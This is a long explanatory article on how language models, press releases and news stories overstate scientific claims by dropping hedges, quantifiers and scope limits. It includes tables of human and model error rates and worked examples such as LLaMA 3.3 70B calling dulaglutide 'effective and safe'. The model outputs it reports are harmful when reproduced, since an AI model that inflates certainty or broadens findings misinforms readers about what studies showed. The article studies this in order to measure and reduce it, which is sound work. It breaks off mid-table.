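# Training language models to preserve the hedges and scope of scientific claims

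## What a faithful summary of a scientific claim has to keep

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, summarise scientific papers, rewrite them in plain language and answer questions about them. Their summaries are mostly fluent and on topic, but they often state a finding more firmly or apply it more broadly than its authors did. A *hedge* is a word or phrase that marks a claim as uncertain, such as "may", "suggests" or "cannot exclude". The *scope* of a finding is the range of people, conditions, doses, comparisons and time to which its authors apply it. Dropping a hedge produces *certainty inflation*, and dropping a limit on scope produces *overgeneralization*. Both errors can occur without any invented facts, so a reader who checks a summary only for made-up findings will miss them.

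### A worked example

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 model-written summaries with the original scientific texts. One of those texts reported a trial of dulaglutide, a weekly injection for type 2 diabetes. It concluded that dulaglutide, at 0.75 or 1.5 mg a week, was superior to placebo in improving blood sugar control through 26 weeks in youths with type 2 diabetes, with or without metformin or basal insulin as background treatment. It also reported that the drug had no effect on body-mass index. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B turned this into a sentence calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in youths with the disease.

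The summary keeps the drug, the disease and the rough age group, but omits the two doses, the placebo, the background treatment and the 26-week limit. Replacing "superior to placebo" with "effective" leaves the reader to guess what the drug was better than, and some will guess metformin. The 26-week limit matters because participants on placebo then began taking dulaglutide, according to the abstract of *Once-Weekly Dulaglutide for the Treatment of Youths with Type 2 Diabetes* (2022), so the trial no longer had a placebo group to compare with. The summary also omits the BMI result, which matters because drugs of this class often bring weight loss in adults and an informed reader may assume the same here. Changing "was" to "is" also turns a result from a trial of 154 young people into a claim about youths generally.

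The model also described dulaglutide as "safe", but the abstract's conclusion doesn't assess safety. Elsewhere, the abstract reports more gastrointestinal side effects with dulaglutide than with placebo, and a safety profile consistent with the one in adults. Summarizing those findings as "safe" is generous. The phrase "treatment option" also goes slightly beyond reporting a result, towards suggesting clinical use.

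Lack of room does not explain the loss. *Data Shows Potential Breakthrough Treatment Option for Glucose Management in Adolescents*, the American Diabetes Association's press release on the same trial, gives both doses, the placebo, the 26 weeks, the background treatment and the BMI result in one sentence, though its headline is open to question. People make these cuts too, as the trade outlet HCPLive did when it headlined its report of the trial in nearly the model's words.

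### The checklist

The dulaglutide sentence shows most of the losses a summariser has to avoid, and other cases show the rest. In the table below, the pairs on duration, tense, causal strength and advice condense sentences that models wrote in the tests by Peters and Chin-Yee. The pairs on population, dose and null results come from the dulaglutide trial. The hedge and limitation pairs build on examples in *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026), a study of diagnostic uncertainty in clinical notes. The quantifier pair comes from *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026).

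| Element | Source | Rendering that loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | possible pneumonia | pneumonia |
| Quantifier | some people benefit from a Mediterranean diet | people benefit from a Mediterranean diet |
| Population | patients aged 10 to 17 with a BMI above the 85th percentile | young patients |
| Dose and comparator | 0.75 or 1.5 mg a week was superior to placebo | the drug is effective |
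| Duration | aspirin led to more blood clots than enoxaparin within 90 days | enoxaparin prevents clots better than aspirin |
| Tense | caffeinated coffee did not result in more premature heartbeats | caffeinated coffee does not cause more premature heartbeats |
| Causal strength | each extra healthy factor was associated with a lower risk of diabetes | each extra healthy choice lowers the risk of diabetes |
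| Null result | better blood sugar control, no effect on BMI | better blood sugar control |
| Stated limitation | poor contrast timing limited the scan; pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded | the scan showed no pulmonary embolism |
| Description, not advice | the findings have implications for government communicators | government communicators should consider more formal designs |

A summary can keep a hedge but change its strength. Du and colleagues sort the wording of diagnoses into five levels. These run from conditions that the writer confidently calls absent ("no evidence of"), through those that are probable ("likely", "suspicious for"), possible ("may", "cannot exclude") and indeterminate ("unclear", "equivocal"), to those that the writer names only as something to check ("workup for", or a bare question mark). Changing "possible" to "likely" still sounds cautious, but it turns a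 possible diagnosis into a probable one. A small change in wording can also move a diagnosis from one end of the scale to the other. "Rule out pneumonia" is an instruction to look for pneumonia, whereas "ruled out pneumonia" means that the patient does not have it.

Removing a quantifier leaves what linguists call a *generic*, a statement about a whole category with no "some", "most" or "75%" in it. Generics are ambiguous. "Children like sweets" may refer to some children, most of them or all of them, and the reader has to decide which. Peters and colleagues gave 432 people and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek, 18 research conclusions, each written as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge. Participants rated how broadly each conclusion applied on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". The past tense lowered ratings by 0.36 points on average and hedging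 by 0.30, which are modest shifts but come from changing only a word or two. Psychologists and biomedical researchers interpreted the generics more narrowly than laypeople did, while both models interpreted them more broadly. A scientist may therefore write "statins reduce cardiovascular events" with a particular kind of patient in mind and be understood to mean nearly everyone. Because tense also affects how broadly readers interpret a claim, a faithful summary has to keep it too.

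A scientific claim can report an association, a possible cause or a definite cause, in increasing order of causal strength. In the diabetes example, women with more of the healthy factors may also differ from other women in income, diet or medical care. Those differences could explain the result, but a summary that changes "was associated with" to "lowers" rules that possibility out. A recommendation goes further than a causal claim because it also depends on harms, costs and alternatives that the study may not have measured. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that researchers may have deliberately avoided making a recommendation because they lacked the evidence to support it.

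A summary can also make a claim less certain while broadening its scope. In the aspirin case, LLaMA 3.3 70B added the hedge "the study suggests" and kept the setting of hip or knee replacement surgery, but left out the 90-day period and the fact that the patients were having surgery for osteoarthritis. Adding "suggests" to a sentence does not restore its scope. It can also introduce *certainty deflation*, where a summary makes a finding sound less certain than it was. Changing "was superior to placebo" to "may help some patients" misreports the trial, just as "effective and safe" does.

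Because no summary can keep everything, the checklist should let a summary omit whole claims, but not the limits on the claims it keeps. A short summary of the dulaglutide trial can skip the fasting glucose result and lose only *coverage*, the share of the source's claims that appear in the summary. If it keeps "superior" but drops "to placebo", it changes the reported result. Null results and harms are harder to place because they are formally separate claims but often bear on the claims that remain. For example, a summary that calls a drug safe also has to report its side effects.

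### Why scientists hedge

Scientists hedge often. *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (Hyland, 2005) reports an average of 14.6 hedges per 1,000 words in 56 research articles from eight disciplines, with 20.0 in marketing and 8.2 in electrical engineering. Hyland attributes this to overlapping motives. A biologist who writes "X may cause Y" is often being exact about the state of knowledge. She may also be protecting herself, since strong claims help careers but a failed one does less damage if its author didn't fully commit to it. And she is being polite to expert readers, who decide whether the claim becomes accepted knowledge and dislike being told that the matter is settled.

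A hedge is informative about the evidence only when the writer used it to be exact, and Hyland concedes that one often cannot tell which motive lies behind a given "may". Some hedging is convention; according to a teaching page from City University of Hong Kong, a certain amount of it now serves to match an established style. In "may possibly correspond", a physics example from Hyland, an editor could delete "possibly" without losing information, but deleting "may" as well would turn a conjecture into a result. The "possible" in a radiologist's "possible pneumonia" also matters because, as Du and colleagues observe, a possible diagnosis may call for another scan, while a definite one may lead straight to treatment.

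A summary has to preserve the strength of the claim, but it can use fewer hedge words. When a summariser cannot tell whether a hedge is informative, keeping it is safer, because losing a needed "may" can change the finding, which is worse than including an extra word. Keeping it still has a drawback, since some of the people whom Peters and colleagues surveyed thought "might" was nearly empty, and one wrote that such a conclusion "doesn't need any study at all to say that". The doses, the comparison group and the number of weeks often convey how far a result can be trusted better than another modal verb would.

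Hyland found that articles contained almost three times as many hedges as university textbooks in the same three disciplines. Textbook authors need fewer hedges because they mostly present knowledge that their field has already accepted, and readers learn to take the unhedged style as a sign of that acceptance. A model that summarizes a new paper in this style therefore presents the paper's claim as accepted before other researchers have accepted it.

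### Faithful, true and well calibrated

*Source fidelity* is agreement between a summary and its source in content, scope and certainty, whether or not the source is right. Peters and Chin-Yee applied this standard. They took the scientists' own generalizations as the baseline, without assessing whether those were justified, and counted the cases in which a model went beyond them.

A summary can be factually accurate without being faithful, as the dulaglutide sentence shows. The review *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists for the Treatment of Type 2 Diabetes* records that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved the drug for patients aged 10 and over with type 2 diabetes, so one could fairly defend "an effective and safe treatment option" as roughly true. It is still an unfaithful summary, because the reader asked what this trial found and would now credit it with more than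 its authors concluded. A summary can also be faithful but wrong if it carefully reports a study that later trials overturn, or a paper that is, in the terms of *RIGOURATE* (2026), overstated relative to its own evidence.

The third test concerns the model's own confidence. A forecaster is *well calibrated* if the things she calls 90 per cent likely happen about 90 per cent of the time, and researchers ask whether the same is true of language models. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) examines phrases such as "I'm fairly sure" in a model's own answers. A summary has to convey the confidence of the scientists who made the claim instead.

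In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat expressed certainty as separate from both factuality and calibration. In one of their examples, a radiology report gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrased the report and attributed the space to COPD outright. If the patient did have COPD, the paraphrase would be accurate. If the model was 90 per cent confident, and is right nine times in ten when it is that confident, the model would also be well calibrated. The paraphrase would still misreport the radiologist, who had left other diagnoses open, and a doctor reading it would have no reason to look for them.

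Checking each sentence against a citation is not enough to establish fidelity either. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) study reports that models write from many documents. They call a claim "smoothed" if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. A checker that tests only whether some cited source supports the claim can pass it. Two of the patterns they describe, "scope expansion" and "premature closure", are already on the checklist under other names. In premature closure, words such as "definitively proves" present a question as settled when the sources leave it open. Another pattern, "unsupported composition", arises when a writer combines findings. One model claimed that three techniques together would keep a very large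 AI system fast. The sources showed that each technique could save computation in particular settings, but none had tested the three together.

Whether a summary is faithful also depends on which text it is compared with. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used a language model to rate how strongly the main result was stated in different parts of thousands of articles from eight journals. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion section and stronger in the abstract. The ratings come from one model and cover one publisher's journals, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But a summary can match the abstract and still state the claim more strongly than the full paper does, so anyone who builds or judges a summariser has to decide whether its summaries should match the abstract or the full paper.

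### How developers build a language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word, given the text so far. In *pretraining*, developers feed it an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. They then *fine-tune* it on examples of requests paired with good answers. In *preference training*, which follows, people or other models compare alternative answers, and developers adjust the model towards the ones these raters prefer. A common method is to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the raters' choices, and then to use *reinforcement learning*, in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Reinforcement learning can also use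 other scores, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. These later stages discourage the model from dropping hedges only if the example answers, the raters or the scoring rule take hedges into account.

A trained language model writes a sentence by drawing one token at a time from its probabilities. The *temperature* setting, *T*, controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable tokens. If the network gives token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, the probability of drawing that token is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*). Suppose that at *T* = 1 the next word is "causes" with probability 0.5, "may" with 0.3 and "could" with 0.2. At *T* = 0.5 the probabilities become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and at *T* = 0 the model picks "causes" every time. Programmers who use a model through its developer interface can often set the temperature, while chat websites usually fix it without showing it to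 users. A low temperature makes the output more repeatable, but it favours the cautious word only where that word was already the most likely.

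## How press releases and news reports change scientific claims

Researchers have measured how faithfully people summarise science for the public. Most of these studies follow claims from a new paper to a university or journal press release, and then to the news stories that draw on the release. Each rewriting can make a claim stronger or broader, so the error rates at each step give a human baseline for models.

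### How often releases and news go beyond the paper

A group at Cardiff University produced most of the evidence. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011 about health-related papers, and 668 news stories about the same papers. Coders compared each release and story with its paper but did not judge whether the paper was right, so they measured source fidelity, as Peters and Chin-Yee later did for language models.

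The coders looked for three kinds of exaggeration:

- advice that was more direct or explicit than any in the paper;
- causal claims from correlational data, meaning data from studies that observed people without assigning them to a treatment;
- claims about humans from research on animals, cells or computer simulations.

The scale for causal claims had seven steps. The upper steps, from weakest to strongest, were "associated with", "linked to", "might increase", "can increase" and "increases". A press release or news story counted as exaggerated if its main claim ranked higher on the scale than any statement in the paper's abstract or discussion.

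Two follow-ups used nearly the same method. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) applied it to 534 releases from eight journals, including *The Lancet*, the *BMJ*, *Nature* and *Science*, in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) applied it to 348 newer releases from the same 20 universities, in a replication also titled *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*.

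| Releases | Kind of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the release did | News that exaggerated when the release did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 (Sumner and colleagues) | Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| | Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| | Human claims | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |
| Journals, 2011 (Sumner and colleagues) | Advice | 23% | 46% | 25% | 2.4 |
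| | Causal claims | 21% | 80% | 26% | 11 |
| | Human claims | 11% | too few stories | too few stories | – |
| Universities, 2014–15 (Bratton and colleagues) | Advice | 51% | 49% | 60% | 0.7 |
| | Causal claims | 27% | 82% | 16% | 24 |
| | Human claims | 21% | 72% | 9% | 27 |

In the 2014 study, 81% of news stories overstated causal claims when the press release had done so, compared with 18% when it had not. Exaggeration was therefore about four and a half times as common in the first group, but the odds ratio was 20. An odds ratio divides the odds of exaggeration in one group by the odds in the other, and it can make a difference look larger than the percentages do.

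The percentages for releases also apply only to subsets of the releases, a limit missing from the 2014 paper's abstract. The abstract reports that 40% of the press releases contained exaggerated advice, but this is 85 of the 213 cases where the paper, the release or the news gave some advice. Those 85 are 18% of all 462 releases. Similarly, the 33% refers to 182 releases on correlational studies and the 36% to 105 releases on non-human research.

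Exaggeration in press releases was linked to exaggeration in news for causal claims in all three datasets, but for advice the link disappeared in the replication. Bratton and colleagues suspect that the way they measured exaggerated advice is the reason. For example, if a study finds that chocolate eaters have less disease, a press officer may add a warning not to overindulge. The coders had to count that warning as exaggerated advice because it wasn't in the paper, even though it made the message more cautious.

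*Reporting health services research to a broader public* found lower rates. Of the 156 publications for lay readers it examined, only four made causal statements that were missing from the scientific paper, and three generalised beyond the setting studied. The material and the coding both differ from Cardiff's, so the gap has several possible explanations, but rates from university health releases clearly should not be used as a baseline for all human science writing.

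### Does exaggeration win coverage, and do caveats lose it?

In the 2014 study, exaggerated releases got slightly more coverage. Of the releases that overstated cause, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, and the gap was also seven points for advice and for human claims. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the confidence intervals (the ranges of true differences reasonably compatible with the data) included gains of more than 20 points. Among the journal releases, those with exaggerated advice got less coverage (34% against 53%), while those with exaggerated causal claims got more (66% against 49%), though the causal difference was again not significant. In a Dutch study of 129 university releases, described by Bratton and colleagues, exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to reach the news. The evidence therefore doesn't rule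 out a benefit from exaggeration, and the UK studies were too small to measure one precisely.

The evidence on caveats is more reassuring. The Cardiff group defined a caveat as an explicit statement of what a study could not show, such as a sentence explaining that people with high vitamin D levels might simply be healthier in general. Sumner and colleagues pooled the university and journal releases from 2011 and found caveats on only about one in seven of the relevant claims. Releases with a caveat on a causal claim reached the news more often than those without (63% against 47%). Releases with a caveat on advice reached the news less often (48% against 56%), but the difference was not significant. News stories were also more likely to include a caveat on a causal claim when the release did (46% against 10%). Sumner and colleagues warn that this might change if caveats became common, because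 journalists might then ignore them.

In an experiment that Bratton and colleagues summarise, trainee journalists chose the most newsworthy stories from sets of releases that differed only in the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither seemed to affect their choices, which they said they had based mostly on the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience.

### Do releases cause the exaggeration in the news?

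Nearly all of these results are associations. A striking finding might lead a press officer and a journalist to make the same overstatement, even if the journalist never read the release. Tracing particular words can partly rule this out. *Risk messages relating to fertility and pregnancy* traces the coverage of a study of "locus of control", a personality measure of how much people feel they can influence what happens to them. The press release changed this to "thinking positively during pregnancy", which suggests optimism more than control. All 16 media reports mentioned thinking positively, and 14 put it in the headline. It is unlikely that they all made the same error independently.

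Stronger evidence requires changing the releases. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial with nine UK press offices, which sent in 312 releases before issuing them. The researchers suggested a headline and main claim that matched the evidence for one group of releases, and an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect for another. A third group received both suggestions, and a control group received an irrelevant edit, such as "drink" for "beverage". To match the evidence, claims from observational studies were to use "may" or "linked to", and claims from experiments were to use a plain causal verb, so an unnecessary hedge on an experimental result also counted as an error.

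The randomised comparison found little effect. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases where the researchers had set out to align the press release with it, and in 52% where they had not. This small but statistically significant difference came from the group with both suggestions, where 62% of headlines matched. In the group with alignment alone, 49% matched, slightly below the control group's 52%. The differences for main claims (62% against 60%) and for causality statements (15% against 10%) were not significant.

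A measurable difference between the trial's intervention and control releases was hard to create because press offices often rejected the suggestions and many control releases were already cautious. In the issued releases on observational studies, main claims matched the evidence in 91% of cases with the intervention and 82% without it.

Adams and colleagues also compared the releases by their final content, regardless of assigned group, and found much larger differences. Headlines matched the evidence in 60% of stories when the release headline did and in 32% when it did not. A causality statement appeared in 20% of stories when the release had one, compared with under 1% otherwise. This comparison is not randomised, so press offices that wrote careful releases might also differ from the others in other ways. The trial therefore shows a small effect on headlines, while the case for a large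 one still rests on association, supported by the fact that journalists are known to work from releases. The trial is more useful to press officers worried about losing coverage, because 55% of releases reached the news whether or not the researchers had tried to align their claims with the evidence.

Press officers may have been changing their habits already. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) compared releases from the first halves of 2014 and 2015, before and after the widely publicised first Cardiff study appeared in December 2014. The releases came from the 20 universities in that study and from the *BMJ*, which had published it. The researchers removed references to the year so that coders would not know which period a text came from. Among the 98 releases on correlational studies whose papers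 made no causal claim, the share that overstated cause fell from 28% to 13%.

The fall was barely statistically significant, and the design had no comparison group of press offices unaware of the study. On a similar measure the rate in 2011 had been 19%, so the 2014 rate may have been unusually high. In *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2020) also found a decline and wrote that its cause needed more research.

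In the news, overstatement fell from 30% to 20%, but the drop was not statistically significant. This is not evidence that releases have no influence on the news. Bratton and colleagues calculated that if about 70% of stories overstate cause after an overstated release and 15% do so after other releases, a fall from 28% to 13% in the releases would lower the rate in the news only from about 30% to 22%. A change that small is easy to miss in a sample this size.

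### Why the wording changes

Sumner and colleagues assign most of the responsibility for exaggeration in university press releases to the scientists, who help draft most releases and approve them before they go out. They see both scientists and press officers as under pressure, because universities compete for attention and journalists have to produce more copy in less time. The lower rates of exaggeration in journal releases fit this account, since there are few elite journals and newsrooms already plan around their publication dates. These rates fit less well with the idea that scientists restrain overeager press offices, because scientists usually have less say over a journal's release than over their university's.

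A paper also has a different audience from a press release or news report. *Communicating astrobiology and the search for life elsewhere* compared papers, releases and news on the same results, and found the least speculation and the fewest promises in the papers. It attributes this partly to the risk that authors who speculate without warrant will lose credibility among their peers. That risk is smaller in a text for the general public.

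Much of the change is probably unintentional. A writer who wants short sentences and direct verbs will turn "might increase" into "boosts". News stories put their main claim first, so a reader who stops at the headline misses any qualification further down. A sub-editor often writes that headline, and may never have seen the release. Animal research involved a more specific motive. Researchers and press officers told the Cardiff group that leaving out the animals avoided drawing attention to the laboratories that kept them. From 2014 most of the universities signed an agreement to be open about animal research in their media releases, and the rate of exaggerated claims about humans fell from 36% in 2011 to 21% in the 2014–15 sample.

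Journalists seldom quote an independent expert who could correct a press release. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* (Bossema, Burger and colleagues, 2019) combined the UK data from 2011 with the Dutch sample. In the UK, 64% of stories copied a quotation from the release, and in both countries only about 7% had a new quotation from an independent expert. Of the 46 stories with such a quotation, six (13%) exaggerated the causal claim, compared with 172 of the 612 without one (28%). New quotations from all sources, taken together, made no difference to exaggeration. Six stories are too few for a precise estimate, and the expert quotation may not explain the lower rate, because journalists who call an outside expert probably have more time or take more care.

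### A release and its paper side by side

In October 2026 the University of California, Berkeley issued a release headlined "Using AI for just 10 minutes erodes your ability to persist at hard things". The release was about *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. The text of the release called the research a "landmark study", according to *Are scientists to blame for sensationalist science news?* (Cutts, 2026).

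| Headline | Paper |
|---|---|
| "Using AI" | an assistant that gave complete answers on request, then disappeared without warning |
| "for just 10 minutes" | sessions of 10 to 15 minutes |
| "erodes" | participants took the test immediately; nobody knows whether the effect lasts for hours or days |
| "your" | US-based participants from an online recruitment platform |
| "ability to persist" | how often people skipped three test problems, with no penalty for wrong answers and no pay at stake |
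| "at hard things" | fraction problems and reading-comprehension questions |

People who had used the assistant solved fewer test problems than the control group in all three experiments. The evidence on persistence is weaker. In the first fractions experiment, they skipped 20% of problems and the control group skipped 11%. In the reading experiment, the rates were 8% and 1%. The second fractions experiment was the largest and corrected a flaw in how the first had excluded participants. Its rates were 10% and 7%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

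The biologist Carl Bergstrom criticised the release online, comparing the experiment to giving some people shovels and others trowels, then taking the shovels away halfway through. Rachit Dubey, one of the paper's authors, replied that "the press" had misrepresented the study and that the authors were not at fault. Bergstrom answered that scientists can correct their own university's release, though not a newspaper story, and have a duty to do so. Cutts agrees with him on this point and describes releases as advertisements that institutions write to attract the media.

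The paper itself contains some of the strong wording, though. Its title is a generic in the present tense, and its introduction includes the sentence "Our results suggest that AI assistance erodes precisely these capacities", meaning the ability to regulate effort and persist through difficulty. The introduction also includes a caution about reading the results as broad evidence for all tasks. The headline keeps the verb "erodes" but drops both "suggest" and the caution. *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance* (Cramer, 2026) had made a stronger claim five months before the Berkeley release. In Engadget's *There's yet another study about how bad AI is for our brains*, Dubey himself warned of a generation "who will not know what they're capable of".

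### Which human measures can serve as a baseline for models

The Cardiff coding of causal claims would have missed the Berkeley headline. It covers only correlational studies, and the headline described randomised experiments whose paper already made a causal claim. The headline changed the claim's scope, but the Cardiff scales record a change of scope only when a claim about animals, cells or simulations becomes a claim about people.

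Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, measured distortions closer to those researchers test for in models. People with a degree in a relevant field rated 800 pairs, each matching a finding from a paper with a news sentence or tweet reporting it. News reports made a stronger causal claim than the paper in 14% of pairs, expressed more certainty in 33%, and were more general in 43% and less general in 29%. In one pair, the paper found a correlation between fathers' conversations about weight and adolescents' dieting, but the report claimed that talking to kids about their weight "could" lead to eating disorders. The report added a hedge but changed fathers to parents and a correlation to a cause, much as a model did with the aspirin trial.

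These percentages are rough. The raters agreed only modestly more than they would have by chance (a kappa of about 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement), whereas the Cardiff coders reached 0.88 in 2014. Wührl and colleagues also excluded pairs in which the report nearly repeated the paper's wording, which probably makes distortion look more common than it is in news as a whole.

Counting words takes less work, but it doesn't directly measure how strong a claim is. In *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, Eagle and Sherry (2026) studied 61 releases on chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease found in people with repeated head impacts. They gave words such as "cause" and "increase" two points, "suggest" and "risk" one, and "associated" none, then averaged the points in each text. By this measure, 64% of releases were more deterministic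 than their abstracts. But "does not cause" scores the same as "causes", and the release with the worst score contained only one word from the list. Trained classifiers can take the whole sentence into account. Yu and colleagues built such classifiers to compare the claims in releases with those in papers, as did *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025).

The causal scale is the Cardiff measure that best suits language models, because a coder can rate a model's sentence on it as easily as a press officer's. Its middle steps are less reliable, since readers do not consistently read "might increase" as a stronger claim than "linked to" or "associated with". Bratton and colleagues therefore counted an overstatement only when a claim about correlational data reached "can cause" or "causes". The advice measure needs a better definition before anyone uses it as a benchmark, and the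 news coverage measure has no equivalent for a model.

A model that summarises a paper rewrites it once, so its error rate is most comparable to that of press releases, 21% to 33% of which overstated cause when the study was correlational. The overall rate in the news, 38% to 49% in the same three datasets, includes errors that journalists took from the releases. Even the press release rate is only a rough guide, because the coders took the main claim from the opening of each release, and checking the whole of a model's summary gives more chances to find a fault. A fair comparison would have people and models summarise the same papers, with both sets of summaries coded in the same way.

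## How often language models overstate what they summarise

The main figures for language models come from three studies. Peters and Chin-Yee counted summaries that broadened a study's conclusions. Belem and colleagues counted rewritten sentences that sounded more or less certain than the originals, and Du and colleagues counted diagnoses that lost their "possible" or "likely" when a model reworked a clinical document. In each study, most errors overstated the original claim. The error rates range from 2% to about 75%, largely because the researchers gave the models different texts and counted different changes.

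### Broader conclusions

Peters and Chin-Yee gave ten models 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary ones such as *Nature* and *Science*. They collected 4,300 summaries of these abstracts under varying prompts and settings, and 600 summaries of 100 full-length articles on clinical studies. Two experts coded every source and summary as broad or restricted. A text counted as broad if any of its results appeared as a generic claim, in the present tense or as a recommendation, and as restricted otherwise.

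All ten models summarised the 100 medical abstracts in response to a plain request, so that task gives the clearest comparison between them. Twenty of the abstracts already had a broad conclusion.

| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion | Restricted abstracts made broad | Broad abstracts made restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | – | – |
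| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 14 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 22 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | 26 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 29 | 3 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 48 | 3 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 71 | 2 |

The first four models were in wide use when the study began in January 2024, and the researchers tested the other six in March 2025. The dashes mark breakdowns that the paper gives only for all 200 abstracts.

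Only 80 of the medical abstracts had restricted conclusions that a summary could broaden. LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened 71 of them (89%), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 14 (18%). The paper's best-known figure, 26–73% for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, is the net increase in broad conclusions per 100 abstracts and also includes results from other prompts. The 73% comes from a prompt that told LLaMA to avoid inaccuracies, an instruction that made most models' summaries broader.

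LLaMA 3.3 70B's summaries had 39 times the abstracts' odds of a broad conclusion, though the share of texts with one was about four and a half times as high (89% against 20%). Peters and Chin-Yee report that Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries had twice as many broad conclusions as the abstracts, that result is weak reassurance about the model. They list ChatGPT-4.5 among the models that did differ significantly, but it produced only one more broad summary than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its p-value of 0.047 is above the corrected threshold of 0.025 that they set for the analysis.

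Most of the broadening came from generics and tense. Of the 200 summaries GPT-4 Turbo wrote in response to the plain request, 51 introduced a generic, 41 moved a result from the past to the present tense and five turned a description into advice. Models sometimes narrowed a conclusion instead. Claude 2 did so for 13 abstracts and broadened the conclusion for 10, but each of the six newer models broadened conclusions at least four times as often as it narrowed them.

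Newer models mostly did worse than older ones from the same developer. The LLaMA comparison is the cleanest because the researchers ran both versions through a developer interface at a temperature of 0.7. The older version produced 51 broad summaries and the newer one 89. Claude's count rose from 19 to 31 and then 40, but the researchers used the newer Claude models through a chat website, where the temperature was unknown. ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception, producing fewer broad summaries than GPT-4 Turbo.

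Peters and Chin-Yee raise the objection that some of these changes may be reasonable. Science depends on generalizing from samples when the evidence allows it. Members of the public want to know what a result means for them now, and a generic statement can make a complicated finding easier to grasp. They reply that a person who asks only for a summary should get conclusions of the same breadth as the original's.

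That reply establishes what counts as unfaithful, but not how serious each case is. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek summarised a study of weight-loss surgery and changed "was associated with" to "is associated with" a lower incidence of certain cancers. It kept the comparison with patients who had no surgery and the restriction to adults with obesity. In the earlier diabetes example, ChatGPT-4o turned an association into a cause. Each summary counts as one overgeneralization. The change of tense is not harmless, but it is less serious than the causal claim, so the count of 48 abstracts whose claims ChatGPT-4o broadened does not mean 48 errors as serious as the one about diabetes.

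### More certain sentences

Belem and colleagues measured certainty but not scope. They used 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, about half of them hedged. Five models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote each scientific finding as a *New York Times* journalist might, and simplified each X-ray sentence for a patient. The models were GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

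A *model judge* (a language model that grades texts in place of a human rater) then compared each rewrite with its original. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, matched the human consensus at least as well as a typical individual rater did. It was not told which text was the original, and it rated one text as "clearly" or "slightly" more confident than the other, or found no clear difference. Both clear and slight differences counted as shifts.

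By this measure, the models changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific findings when they paraphrased them and 44% to 75% when they wrote them up as news. The rates for X-ray sentences were lower, at 24% to 38% for paraphrases and 13% to 27% for simplified versions. When Gemini paraphrased a conjecture that the happiness of having a child "may be" strongest the first time, it changed "may be" to "is".

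Most of the shifts were slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only those that the judge called clear, the rate for news rewriting fell to between 4% and 16%. These lower rates are a better guide to how often a rewrite is badly wrong, while the rates that include slight shifts show how rarely the models left a claim's certainty unchanged.

Most models made a sentence more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made it less certain. GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 70B were roughly balanced on the scientific findings, and Llama reduced the certainty of the X-ray sentences more often than it increased it. A hedged sentence has more room to gain certainty than to lose it, so Belem and colleagues also compared the 100 most hedged findings with the 100 most confident. Every model except GPT-5.4-nano made 50% to 75% of the hedged group more certain but only 20% to 50% of the confident group less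 certain, so lack of room does not explain the imbalance.

The five models are mostly small and cheap, so the researchers repeated the news task with larger models from three of the same families. The last column of the table shows the difference between the two columns before it.

| Model | Any shift | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
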